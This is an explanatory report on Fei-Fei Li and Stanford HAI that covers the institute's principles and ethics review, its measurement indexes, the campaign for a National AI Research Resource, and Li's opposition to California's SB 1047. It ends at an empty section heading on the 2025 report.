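# Fei-Fei Li and Stanford HAI: human-centered AI, public computing and AI policy

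## What Stanford HAI is and how it puts "human-centered" into practice

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or Stanford HAI, spans all seven schools of Stanford University. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy launched it in March 2019. It funds research on artificial intelligence (AI), publishes measurements of the field, teaches, and advises governments. Li also speaks on AI policy in her own right. She opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 and co-led a report for the state in 2025, and she argues that policy should follow science, not science fiction. Her opinions do not bind the institute, whose scholars disagree among themselves, particularly on AI safety.

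### The founders and the three principles

Li moved from China to New Jersey at 15, studied physics at Princeton, and as a young professor built ImageNet, a database of millions of labeled images. In *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, Gioino (2026) credits ImageNet with helping in 2012 to set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to her Stanford HAI profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, she joined Stanford in 2009, directed its AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018, and spent a sabbatical from January 2017 to September 2018 as a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.

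Etchemendy, a logician, was Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer, until 2017. He and Li describe the institute's founding in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). In the summer of 2016, in her driveway, Li complained to him that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. As provost he had brought technology into the humanities, and she wanted to bring the humanities into technology. She then saw at Google how much money industry was putting into AI, and when Etchemendy stepped down as provost, she asked him to run the new institute with her.

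The founders announced the plan in October 2018, the month after Li's sabbatical ended, in the essay *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (Stanford HAI, 2018). They argued that AI should take on more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect, that continuing study of its effects on society should guide its development, and that it should enhance people rather than replace them. By the launch five months later, they had arranged these ideas to match the initials HAI: human impact, augmentation and intelligence.

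The first principle requires a research team to forecast whom its work will affect and adjust the design accordingly, which takes economists, lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. The second requires the team to identify whom the tool helps, such as a nurse or a teacher, and build around that person's work. The third encourages researchers to draw ideas from neuroscience and psychology, on the assumption that machines will need flexibility like ours, so it is more a scientific program than an ethical rule. The first sets a procedure but doesn't specify which effects are unacceptable, so only the second rules out any particular kind of design.

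In their 2018 essay, Li and Etchemendy described AI as decentralized, with a relatively low barrier to entry, and concluded that people could guide it but nobody could control it. That description of the barrier was soon outdated because compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, was becoming a very high one. By 2020, HAI's leaders were rallying universities and companies behind a national program of shared computing for researchers.

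The institute started large. Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that it had 200 participating faculty and about 55 research teams already receiving support, and that it planned to hire at least 20 more professors. Five years later, Stanford HAI (2024) reported more than $40 million in research funding for more than 300 scholars. The grants range from small seed awards to Hoffman-Yee grants, which gave seven teams a total of $3.5 million in November 2026.

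### The Ethics and Society Review

The first principle has a procedure behind it. American universities already have ethics boards, called Institutional Review Boards, but these protect the people whom a study enrolls or observes. Federal rules tell them to disregard the long-range effects of applying what a study finds, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains, and so a good deal of AI research never comes before them. In 2020 the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein and three colleagues persuaded HAI to try a second kind of review and to tie it to money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

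1. Applicants attach a statement, usually of about a page, to their grant proposal. They name the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that put the principles into effect.
2. HAI judges scientific merit as usual and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty panelists read each proposal, one close to its field and one from a complementary discipline. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, a number the applicants never see.
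4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worried its members most. It clears some with comments only and asks the other teams to respond.
5. Those teams reply in writing or meet with a chair of the panel, more than once if need be. The panel then makes its recommendation. HAI keeps the final decision, and releases the money only when the process is over.

Applicants are now asked for concrete design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which did not protect anyone.

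The review was most useful for a project on AI tutoring. The applicants wrote that their tools would make teachers more effective. The panel asked what in the system would make it better at helping a teacher than at replacing one. It also asked whether rewarding the software for keeping students engaged would lead it to neglect those most likely to drop out. In reply, the team committed to designing every system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room, testing it on diverse groups of students, and working with experts in educational equity. These commitments turned the principle of augmentation into constraints that engineers could follow. In other cases the panel settled for less. One team was building sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use for surveillance. It promised mainly to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, a promise that would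 not bind a company that later copied the technology.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 responded. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whom the panel had cleared at once would do so only if required. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. That estimate is imprecise because so few people responded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77% in *Ethics and society review* (2021), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

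Interviews with 16 researchers show more clearly what "influenced" meant. Four could name something they had changed, including one who had rebuilt the leading research question around privacy. Six more, whose projects had barely begun, expected an effect later. The panelists raised new risks in 26 of the 35 projects but suggested specific remedies only six times. Several researchers complained about this and wanted to know how serious a concern was and what to do about it.

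The evaluation has limits, most of which Bernstein and colleagues point out. They didn't measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant program because of the review. The people who designed the process also ran the study. They didn't measure whether the review prevented harm, which would take years to observe. Every proposal passed in the first year, so the results don't show what the panel would do with a project that shouldn't go ahead, though at least one member had wanted to veto several proposals. Bernstein and colleagues warn that if the review were too lenient, it would become "ethicswashing", a show of ethics without consequences.

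The review grew, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter its organizers sent to the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much academic science (Stanford HAI (2024)). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter gives the hypothetical example of a team that answers every worry about a medical tool with the phrase "augmenting, not replacing". A panel might find the phrase insufficient and ask how the design carries it out. One real project, an algorithm to predict which chemicals are toxic, could have helped someone design poisons. The researchers consulted federal policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. This led the review's organizers to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI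 in biomedicine.

### Measuring the field and teaching officials

HAI's best-known product, the AI Index, began in 2017, before the institute was founded. It compiles data on AI from many sources into an annual report for policymakers, journalists and executives. The latest, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has nine chapters on topics ranging from technical performance to public opinion. It records 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, the most so far, and finds that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries compared.

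Two other tools come from the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which HAI launched in 2021. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is expensive to train and that developers use to build many applications. The most capable foundation models at a given time are called frontier models. With HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, the center runs the same tests on many models and reports accuracy alongside qualities such as fairness and robustness. The center had analyzed more than 30 models this way by early 2024.

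The Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun in 2023, grades companies instead of models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check whether each company discloses enough information on 100 points. These cover what goes into a model (data, labor, compute, energy), the model itself and its risks, and what happens once people use it. A company can therefore score well while selling a mediocre or even a dangerous model, so long as it is candid. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three editions:

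| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score (of 100) | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad grade but gain little from a good one. Across the industry, companies disclosed least about training data, compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society.

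Transparency seems to have fallen between 2024 and 2025, but the 17-point drop in the mean score partly reflects changes to the index. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder, and added four companies that all finished in the bottom half. Other evidence also points to a decline. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the compute and energy behind its model.

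The index also distinguishes openness from transparency, which are often confused. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that releasing these weights reveals nothing about the training data or how the developer assessed the risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies with influential open-weight models, scored 32 and 26 on the index.

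HAI also teaches the people who write and carry out policy. The founders had promised a boot camp for Congress in the summer of 2019, and it launched in 2022, according to the timeline on Stanford HAI's *About* page. Congressional aides spend three days learning from Stanford's researchers how the technology works and how it may affect different industries. In 2023 the institute worked with the White House to develop a training series for federal employees. HAI scholars have also testified before Senate and House committees, and Li and the political scientist Rob Reich met President Biden in 2023 to discuss AI.

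### Corporate money and the first roster

HAI advises governments on AI, which gives it reason to keep some distance from the companies those governments might regulate, but it has never kept much. Of the 17 members of its first advisory council, Adams lists two as affiliated with Google or its parent Alphabet, two with Microsoft, eight with investment firms and only one with a university, John Hennessy of Stanford. In 2022 HAI opened a program for corporate affiliates, with the consulting firm Accenture as its founding member. By March 2024 the program had brought Stanford scholars $10 million in research grants and $9 million in cloud computing credits.

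James Landay, one of the institute's founders, has defended the arrangement by saying that it teaches researchers which problems companies face and lets them influence how those companies use AI. But the companies can also influence the researchers. There is some evidence of independence. The Transparency Index put Google, which has ties to the institute, in a middle group that averaged only 36 points. When Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, the scores were already final, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Corporate money could still affect which questions researchers study, and that would be much harder to detect.

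The other objection is that the institute began with the same lack of diversity its founders had criticized in AI. Li had wanted more women and more people from outside engineering in the field. At the launch, two of the 17 council members, one of the six associate directors and three of the 19 distinguished fellows were women, and most of the fellows were computer scientists. As a remedy, the institute planned to hire from fields across the university, and it sponsored research internships for graduates of AI4ALL, a nonprofit Li co-founded to widen access to AI education.

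### Military AI as a test

In 2018, while Li was at Google Cloud, the company faced a backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. *The New York Times* obtained internal emails in which she supported the contract but worried about how it would look. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, as Gioino recounts. Li told the newspaper that working on any project she thought was meant to weaponize AI was "deeply against my principles". Google did not renew the contract.

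The two statements are compatible only if analyzing drone footage does not count as weaponizing AI. HAI's principles, which she and Etchemendy published later that year, would not have settled that question. Software that sorts footage augments the analyst who watches it, which is consistent with the principles. The duty to study human impact requires a team to consider the people under the drone, but it does not define when the team must stop the project. A similar case arose in the first year of the Ethics and Society Review. Applicants on a satellite-imaging project acknowledged that authoritarian states' militaries might use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had better data. The panelists objected that just naming the danger "does not carry teeth", then cleared the project without asking for a reply.

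In late 2026 Li returned to the subject on the writer Walter Isaacson's podcast. She called it "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that armies would not use AI when they had used every earlier tool from stones to airplanes. Isaacson asked which was more dangerous, the military use of AI or the refusal of technology companies to serve national security. She declined to choose, and said that people sometimes need AI to defend peace and sometimes need to control it to avoid needless harm. Gioino calls this a shift, but it may be smaller than it sounds, since a person can expect armies to use AI and still refuse to build weapons. Still, Li declined to choose even though the 2018 principle seems to suggest an answer.

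### Who runs it now

In 2026 HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, a campus program that had built the university's AI supercomputer, Marlowe. The combined institute kept the HAI name and widened its mission to cover data science. Landay is its director. Li is its founding director, co-chairs the advisory council with Hennessy, and advises Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI.

Li has a second employer, the chipmaker AMD. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a startup whose models let machines understand and move through three-dimensional space. Opponents in the California debate later cited the startup as a reason to doubt her neutrality. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock and completed the purchase on November 16. Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. AMD sells AI processors,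 and any large public computing program of the kind HAI has long asked Washington to fund would have to buy many of them.

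## The campaign for public computing power for AI research

Stanford HAI proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2019, according to its own timeline. The US program would give researchers shared access to compute, data and models. NAIRR now exists as a pilot with a new operations center, but no law establishes it, and it has far less new federal money than its planners requested.

### The argument and its evidence

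Supporters of NAIRR argue that compute, data and talent are concentrating in companies, so universities can't train, inspect or reproduce the leading models. They say this harms independent science and the training of new researchers, and that government should therefore supply the missing resources, as it does with telescopes and particle accelerators.

There is good evidence that AI development is concentrated in industry. HAI's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the previous year's notable models to industry, and the 2024 edition put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $191 million. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* reports that public investment has not kept up with rapid increases in the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and in the cost of the hardware. That finding covers all the sciences, not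 only AI.

The claim about universities is only partly right. Few could spend $191 million on one model, and they would also need the company's training data to reproduce it. But inspection depends on permission as much as on compute, because a company can withhold a model's weights however many chips a university owns. Researchers can examine many open-weight models on modest hardware, and HAI's HELM tests show that a university can learn a good deal about models it didn't build. Public compute would help most with experiments that need many training runs, such as training the same small model on different data to find out what causes a fault.

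The harm to science is mostly a prediction. In June 2026 Li told *Scientific American* that the concentration of resources in companies was "not sustainable in the long term", because basic research trains people and lays the foundation for later technology. She also welcomed the innovation coming out of company laboratories. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the pilot, wrote in September 2025 that many researchers and educators lack critical AI tools. This is evidence of a shortage, but it does not show how much good research has gone undone. Li said in the same *Scientific American* interview that attendance at big AI conferences had grown about tenfold in five years and that the number of students kept multiplying. So the shortage hasn't kept people out of AI, though it may influence which questions they study and whether they stay at universities.

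Even if all of this is true, the government could require companies to give researchers access to their models, or pay for compute through ordinary grants, instead of owning or renting computers itself. Shared computing has the advantage of reaching people at small colleges who have neither a large grant nor a contact at a company.

### From a proposal to a pilot

Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NSF and the White House science office to convene a task force. Li was one of its 12 members, along with Andrew Moore of Google, Michael Norman of the San Diego Supercomputer Center and Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

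While the task force was at work in 2021, Stanford scholars published a blueprint that examined at length whether the government should buy computing time or build its own machines. They recommended both. Researchers could use commercial cloud credits almost at once while the government tried out publicly owned machines, which the scholars expected to be cheaper under heavy, steady use.

The task force finished its plan in January 2023. It proposed that a small office at NSF oversee the program and a separate operating organization run a common portal. The portal would give access to computers, clouds and data from several suppliers rather than to a single giant computer. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that would pay for resources, at $750 million every two years, so that new hardware could replace old.

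President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led NSF to start a pilot in January 2024, according to MeriTalk. NSF planned for it to last two years, according to Axios (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued past its planned end date.

### How researchers use it

Researchers and teachers at US institutions apply through the pilot's website with a short proposal, describing the project, picking resources from a catalog and estimating how much of them the work will need. Reviewers check whether the project suits the program and whether the estimate is reasonable. Successful applicants receive hours on a particular supercomputer, credits for a commercial cloud or a company's models, or access to data and software, but no cash. Awards usually last up to a year.

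The pilot's resources come from both public and private suppliers. NSF and its partner agencies started with six national supercomputers. *NSF Selects TACC Supercomputers for National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) lists two of them, Frontera and Lonestar6, both at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. More than 25 companies and nonprofits also contribute. At the launch, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

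By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators from all 50 states. These figures show that the pilot reaches well beyond a few rich universities. They are less useful for measuring need, because neither announcement gives the number of applicants NSF turned away or how much compute applicants requested. The counts also don't distinguish teams that received all the compute they requested from those that received only a small part of it.

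### The CREATE AI Act

NSF can run a pilot on its own authority, but a later administration could end it. The CREATE AI Act would require NSF to establish NAIRR as a lasting program. According to BillTrack50's summary of the Senate version, NSF would set up an office to manage the program, and the office could charge fees but also offer a free tier. The House version also contains security requirements and reserves a share of the resources for safety research, according to The Lobby News' *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. Neither version would determine how much computing researchers get, since Congress votes on yearly funding separately.

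Members of both parties have supported the bill since its first version in July 2023. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but it never reached a floor vote and expired with that Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025, as the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) reports. Senators reintroduced it on April 29, 2026. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0.

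LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists that vote as the latest action on the bill, and as of early December 2026 neither chamber had passed it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

Few members lose anything by leaving the bill for later, even though it had unanimous support in committee. It may also get tied to the larger dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft bill that includes NAIRR and would let it accept private donations of cash, services and property. Members who want both public computing and state regulation of AI would find those goals in conflict in that draft.

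### What NSF did in 2026

NSF went ahead without the law. In September 2025, its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations center. A year later NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego, which will run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. Norman and Stanzione, from the same two institutions, had helped write the plan for NAIRR.

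The center will build a national portal, coordinate the suppliers, train users and move the working parts of the pilot into a permanent system. The award averages $7 million a year, which pays for the center and its services, but the computing power has to come from elsewhere.

Some of it may come from the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million program that NSF announced on August 4, 2026. In each hub, state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to expand access to computing and train people to use it. The hubs could bring in money from outside the federal government. California has also been planning a public cluster, CalCompute. But states with willing donors and strong universities may build the best hubs, even though researchers elsewhere need them more. NSF has also awarded $83 million for shared data systems, which the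 operations center will connect to NAIRR.

The program's purpose has shifted since HAI proposed it. The task force wanted NAIRR to make AI researchers more diverse, a goal much like Li's in 2016. Bruch's list of its current goals includes training a larger workforce but not diversity. The center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, links its work to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's effort to speed up science with AI. NSF's hubs likewise aim at "AI-enabled scientific discovery". Those are reasonable goals, but a biologist who uses AI to design proteins does not provide an independent check on AI companies. NAIRR's goals still include security, trust and interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Whether NAIRR does what HAI originally argued for will depend on how much of the computing goes to such work.

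The money may also come at the expense of other science, and a laboratory that gains computing hours is no better off if it loses the grant that pays its students. Li complained in her June interview that federal investment in science had not grown for many years. The following month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Lawmakers at the hearing also asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Congress can resist such plans, and its spending bills for 2026 largely rejected the deep cuts proposed for science, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

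### The budget next to company spending

The task force's proposed $2.6 billion for NAIRR comes to about $433 million a year if spread evenly over six years. *Fortune* reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion, roughly 1,700 times NAIRR's proposed yearly budget.

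The ratio shows that no plausible version of NAIRR could let universities compete with these companies in building the largest models. NAIRR could still be useful, because research needs only a fraction of the companies' totals. Those totals include buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and much of the companies' computing serves customers.

If the pilot's 900 or so teams shared the $433 million annual budget equally, each would have about $480,000 a year. If an advanced chip costs $3 an hour and nothing is set aside for running costs, that would pay for about 18 chips running day and night. A team could use them to adapt an open-weight model or train many small models, but not to train anything close to a frontier model.

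### Objections

Some critics think a program like this would strengthen the companies it is supposed to balance. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and the nonprofit Data & Society argued in 2021 that NAIRR would probably rent its computing from the dominant cloud providers. Those companies would then receive public money, and researchers would learn to depend on their tools. If companies donate computing instead, the program doesn't have to pay them, but researchers still depend on them because a company chooses what to give and can stop giving it. Publicly owned machines, as proposed in the Stanford blueprint, would reduce that dependence, and the six supercomputers in the pilot are a start. But the owners of those machines still need chips from a handful of suppliers, including AMD, which now employs Li. A program could limit the problem by buying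 from several companies and making sure users can move their work between systems.

Others object that the sums are too small to study frontier models. The objection is right about training them. A full NAIRR could have paid for Gemini Ultra's training run about twice a year, but only by funding no other projects. Its supporters can reply that much of what scientists want to know about AI doesn't require a frontier model. Researchers can use smaller models to study why networks learn what they do, or how to make training more efficient. The reply is weaker for abilities and dangers that appear only in the largest systems. To study those, outside researchers need access to the companies' own models, which public computing time doesn't provide.

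Another worry is that someone with more compute could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model or train a model to help design a pathogen. Supporters can point out that anyone with a credit card can already rent chips, usually without explaining why, whereas applicants to NAIRR have to identify themselves and describe their project. The Stanford blueprint would also have required an ethics statement, similar to the one in HAI's own grant review, from researchers who wanted large amounts of compute or restricted data. These checks would deter careless projects more than dishonest ones, because reviewers read a short proposal and don't see what the team later runs. Supporters can't rely too heavily on how easy it is to rent chips, though, because if NAIRR makes new research possible, it may also let a few people do harm they otherwise couldn't. But each team is likely to get too little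 compute to add much risk, at least compared with the companies that train the most capable models.

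## Li's opposition to California's SB 1047 and the 2025 report that followed

In 2024 Li became one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By mid-July Li had come out against it, as Fortune (2024) reported. Li (2024) gave her reasons in an opinion article for the same magazine on August 6. Lawmakers heavily amended and passed the bill that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Some of the amendments changed provisions that Li had criticized, so it is fairer to judge her article against the July 3 version, which was current when she wrote it.

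### What the bill required

The July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Lovely (2024) points out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had yet reached the main compute threshold.

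The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. A developer was not responsible for information that people could get elsewhere.

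Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to test the model and add reasonable safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made cloud companies identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

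The state's attorney general could sue developers for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete its model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

In August Wiener accepted a number of changes that the AI company Anthropic had suggested, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The version that the California Legislature passed was looser in most respects, though stricter on audits and publication:

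| Provision | Text when Li wrote | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Fine-tuned models covered | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any cost | Same, but only above $10 million |
| Shutdown | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only the models and derivatives the developer controls |
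| Yearly compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Penalty based on computing cost | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Safety protocol | Copy to a new state agency | Public, with redactions |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Even under the final bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

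### Li's claims and the replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li in an open letter, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied to her in *Fortune* on August 15 with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*.

Li objected that the bill would also hold the original developer liable if someone misused a model, although no developer, least of all "budding coders", can predict every use. Marcus replied that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few extreme harms, not to predict every use. He was right about the range of harms, and the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs would have excluded budding coders. But he understated the duty as it stood in July, when developers also had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Li was right that a developer could be liable after someone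 else's misuse, but only if it had failed in its own duties, a condition her article doesn't mention.

Li's claim about the "kill switch" is mostly wrong. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need one, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else could delete. Marcus and Bengio both answered that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. The July text was less clear than they suggested, because it listed "a covered model" without specifying whose. But it also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a developer had to be able to stop only the derivatives it controlled, so the requirement did not extend to a copy on a student's computer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already stated in a June analysis that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill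 switch". The August amendments removed any remaining doubt.

Li could have made a better case about open-weight models. SB 1047 extended a developer's duties to derivatives of its model, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, so a developer would have had to show that even a copy without safeguards posed no unreasonable risk, or else keep the weights private. Bengio accepted this, writing that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He argued that this was appropriate because nobody can recall a model after its release.

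The bill's effect on academic research would have depended on how companies reacted. It put no duties on a student who studied an open-weight model. But universities rely on models that companies release, and if Meta, for example, had stopped releasing its largest ones, researchers would have lost access to them. That worry was reasonable, but Li overstated it when she predicted a "death knell to academic AI", since every existing model fell below the threshold and would have remained available. Her article also called for more public investment in AI without mentioning that the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

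Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary and described it as a certain amount of compute "or" a cost of $100 million, but a newly trained model had to exceed both. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, because compute measures a model's size better than its danger. The bill's July version let a state agency revise the compute figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, except for inflation adjustments.

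Li was right that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, conceded in *Setting the Record Straight* that it didn't address deepfakes or misinformation, but replied that California needed laws against those harms as well as the ones the bill covered. That answers Li's objection unless one law would crowd out the other, which she didn't argue. Marcus objected that Li said she favored regulation but proposed nothing concrete against mass casualties or large cyberattacks. She had offered to work with Wiener on a better bill but didn't say what it should contain.

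### Three models under the thresholds

If a university spent $20 million on computing to train a model from scratch, neither version of the bill would cover the model, because it would cost less than the $100 million threshold regardless of how many operations the training used.

Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that they would cross it if the country invested in public research as she wanted. This is possible, though a $100 million training run would use nearly a quarter of the yearly budget that planners proposed for the National AI Research Resource. The bill's definition of a "person" ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a public university such as Berkeley may have been exempt, while Stanford, which is private, would not have been. People could misuse a model that powerful whether a university or a company built it, which seems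 a better reason to give universities money to comply than to exempt them.

If a startup spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model, the bill would apply only if the original was a covered model, and the startup's duties would then depend on how much compute it used. The bill's two main limits imply a price of about $1 million for 10²⁴ operations, so $2 million would buy 2 × 10²⁴, a fifteenth of the fine-tuning limit. Under the July text, the original developer would remain responsible. But if computing became 15 times cheaper, the same $2 million would make the startup the developer of a covered model. Li's concern for small companies therefore had some basis until an August amendment added a $10 million minimum. Read literally, the final text treats a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it is unclear who would have been responsible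 for the $2 million version, though lawmakers presumably meant the original developer.

The bill was written for developers like a company that spends $150 million on computing to train a model and then releases the weights. At $100 million per 10²⁶ operations, the company would use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so both versions of the bill would cover its model. It would have to write a safety protocol, test how dangerous the model could become after other people modified it, and be able to shut down its own copies, but not anyone else's. It could owe penalties of up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a repeat, plus damages. Under the final bill, it would owe those penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

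### Congress, World Labs and the veto

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener the day after Li's article appeared. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she raised the same objections about kill switches and open models but did not mention Li. She added that the tests developers would need in order to comply barely existed. On August 15 Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call (2024) reported their argument that developers can't completely control what people do with their products. Lovely writes in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that both their letter and a statement by the former Speaker Nancy Pelosi prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally".

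Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the amended bill's new reporting rules but still opposed it, partly because Californians could download a dangerous model that someone had released in another state. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Gandhi pointed out that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. This would cover large developers but not an anonymous person elsewhere who strips the safeguards from a model and posts it online.

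Neither Li's article nor the biography *Fortune* printed with it mentioned World Labs, the startup she ran. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill. Lovely criticized the omission in *The Nation* on August 15 and accused Li of "parroting" the firm's talking points. His article includes no reply from her. *Fortune* did disclose, below Bengio's article, that Wiener's office had facilitated it.

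Readers and the members of Congress who cited Li as an independent scientist should have known about the investment. Its existence doesn't prove that it shaped her opinion. She had promoted shared resources for academic research for years, and the bill was unlikely to cover World Labs soon. The company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune, and would have had to spend almost half of that on a single training run for the bill to apply. But Andreessen Horowitz had other investments that the bill could affect, including one in OpenAI. Her claim about the kill switch was mistaken whatever her motives.

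In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. Li also thought the threshold was in the wrong place, but she feared that it would cover too many developers. Newsom then asked Li and other experts to help the state develop a different approach.

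### The 2025 report and SB 53

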